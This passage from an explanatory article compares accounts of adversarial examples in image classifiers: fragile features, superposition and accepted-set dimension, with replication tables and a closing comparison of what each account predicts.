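Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random in one version and gave each original class a fixed wrong label in the other. The second version is the stricter test, because a network that relied on what a person can see in the images would learn the wrong label for each class and do worse than chance on clean images.

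*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and another from Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 reply in the online journal *Distill*. Nakkiran had altered the attack so that each image had to fool one network without changing the predictions of other, identically trained networks. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
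|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial but not transferable, random new labels | – | – | 11.3% |
| Adversarial but not transferable, fixed new labels | – | – | 7.8% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second and third rows are strong evidence that ordinary attacks contain patterns that predict the target class in real photographs. The last two rows support Nakkiran's point that some adversarial examples contain almost no such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

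In another reply in *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that robust features leak into the version with random labels and account for a small part of its accuracy. This objection is weaker for the version with fixed labels, where relying on the robust features of the original class would lead to wrong predictions. Goh also noted that, under the definition, adding a useless fragile feature to a robust one could produce a "non-robust feature". Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network trained on such features would not have worked on clean images.

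Crawford and colleagues then tried to measure how common each kind is. For each successful attack, they took four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, and compared their average output on the image before and after the attack altered it. They divided this difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration also shifts the other networks' output from one class to the other, and a score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which they call a bug.

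Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks with changes of 1/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255, the usual attack size. So fragile features dominate in standard tests, but the nearest errors, which determine d(E), may often be bugs. The score would wrongly count a flaw shared by all five networks as a feature.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28% but didn't make the fragile features harder to manipulate. Adversarial training about quadrupled the size of the change needed to manipulate them.

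Ilyas and colleagues present their account as an alternative to concentration of measure, and for photographs the evidence mostly favours theirs. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness, although the input dimension was unchanged. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 rose from 3.7% to 42.2%. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so this method is far from removing all fragile features.

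These explanations suggest where a network's errors come from, and they are consistent with the theorem for the spheres. On MNIST, a half-space along a direction in which digits hardly vary is very close to typical digits. A fragile feature resembles a direction of this kind that also predicts the label.

### Features that share neurons

A newer account looks for the cause inside the network. Each layer represents an image as a list of activations, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If it has to represent more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The value that the network reads for feature j is then

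a_j + Σ a_i·(v_j · v_i), summed over all i other than j

where a_i is the true strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference. It stays small on normal inputs, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their interference adds up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer led the network to represent more of them, and it generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training had the reverse effect and roughly halved the average interference. The experiments are good causal evidence because they tested the relationship in both directions, but only for a network that reconstructs its input rather than classifying it.

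Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they relied on indirect signs. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, adversarial images made with PGD activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis also explain the mislabelled-image experiment this way: the altered images would contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn.

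Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which they could recompute the true label after every change to the input. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer hidden units than classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when it had as many units as classes.

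This fits the error-rate argument just as well. The compressed networks were only somewhat more than 95% accurate, whereas the uncompressed one had learned the true rule and so had essentially no errors for an attacker to find. Compression here explains where the errors come from. In a linear network the predicted change is the gradient, so the close match between PGD's changes and the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, is weaker evidence than it appears. The transfer results are more informative. Attacks transferred to a second network 98% of the time when the data forced both networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

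Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had 2 units for the 10 classes, the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 units, the correlation was only 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have far more than 10 units in that layer and are still very easy to fool, so this overlap is unlikely to be the main cause. However, strong weight decay can bring the correlation back by making the network use fewer dimensions, and earlier layers may have superposition of their own. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

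### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues also explain adversarial examples in terms of dimension. They use the dimension of what they call the perceptual manifold, the set of inputs to which a network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9, rather than the dimension of the input or of the data.

They sampled this set by starting from noise and measured its dimension with the participation ratio, which is based on variance. The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real images. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional set, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d), so they could estimate d from the ratios of these distances. This gave about 20 for real images and at least 500 for the network, which is a lower bound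 because the method underestimates high dimensions.

Even the most robust of the 18 networks they compared had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of the lowest-dimensional classes, with dimensions between 80 and 140, a search that started from noise produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer. For most other networks and classes, the samples still looked like noise.

Their ellipsoid model of the accepted set comes with a distance formula. If the ellipsoid has d dimensions and a random centre, and R is the root-mean-square of its radii, the average squared distance from a random image is approximately

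(n − d)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(d/6) − R } )²

The difference between two random pixel values has variance 1/6, so each of the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has zero width adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends R of that distance towards the image.

Dimension alone has little effect on the distance this formula gives. At n = 3,072, a single point is about 22.6 from a random image. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions has the maximum participation ratio but is still about 21.6 away. The large drop in distance in the paper's example comes from choosing radii between 6 and 30. At full dimension in that example, the formula underestimates the distance, giving 3.3 where the simulation gives about 7, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes.

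The link between lower dimension and higher robust accuracy across the 18 networks is only a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues did not train any of the networks to have a low dimension. The threshold of 0.9 is another problem, besides the bias from starting with noise. When robust networks label a CIFAR-10 image correctly, they typically give that label a probability of only 60% to 70%, so their sampled sets leave out most real images of the class. Some of the difference between networks may therefore reflect confidence rather than robustness.

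The account is compatible with the error-rate argument. Nearly all of the accepted set consists of images that the data distribution would never produce, so the set can be enormous while the test error stays small. Salvatore and colleagues argue against the fragile-features account on the grounds that robust networks shrink the whole accepted set instead of just ignoring certain features. But ignoring fine detail could also shrink the whole set, because noise would need larger and more structured changes before the network became confident about it.

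They also treat adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for aligning AI systems with human values and intentions. Both problems require a system to behave well on exponentially many inputs, which nobody can check one by one. They call the gap between 3,060 dimensions and about 20 "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They warn that getting values right over all possible images and texts may be even harder than getting perception right, which researchers have failed to do for over a decade. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but all their experiments concern image recognition, and none measures whether a system's goals match anyone's intentions.

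### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly in what they expect when test error and training method vary separately.

| Account | A classifier with almost no test error | The same test error, different training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, on concentrated data | can be robust, but need not be | robustness can differ, up to the same limit |
| Codimension | can still fail just off the manifold | robustness depends on what training does off the manifold |
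| Fragile features | still vulnerable if it relies on them | more robust if training discourages them |
| Superposition | still vulnerable if its features interfere | more robust with less interference |
| Dimension of the accepted set | still vulnerable if the dimension is high | more robust if the dimension is lower |

The first column shows that none of the five accounts implies that a very low test error is enough for robustness. Only the error-rate argument treats a low test error as *necessary* for robustness on concentrated data.

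Experiments on images are more relevant to the second column. Stutz and colleagues lowered the test error without changing the training method, and ordinary attacks worked about as well as before. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.9% to 12.2%, but it also raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%. Both results are consistent with an error-rate limit as long as the networks are well below it, but neither follows from it.

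The other four explanations are harder to choose between because adversarial training changes several things at once. It corrects the network's answers off the manifold, discourages fragile features, and seems to reduce both interference and the dimension of the accepted set. A better test would change one of these and hold the rest fixed. The circles with added zeros come close to isolating codimension, and the mislabelled images isolate fragile features fairly well. The cleanest interventions on superposition are still in toy networks. For the accepted set, the obvious experiment would be to train a network to lower the set's dimension directly and see whether the network becomes more robust.
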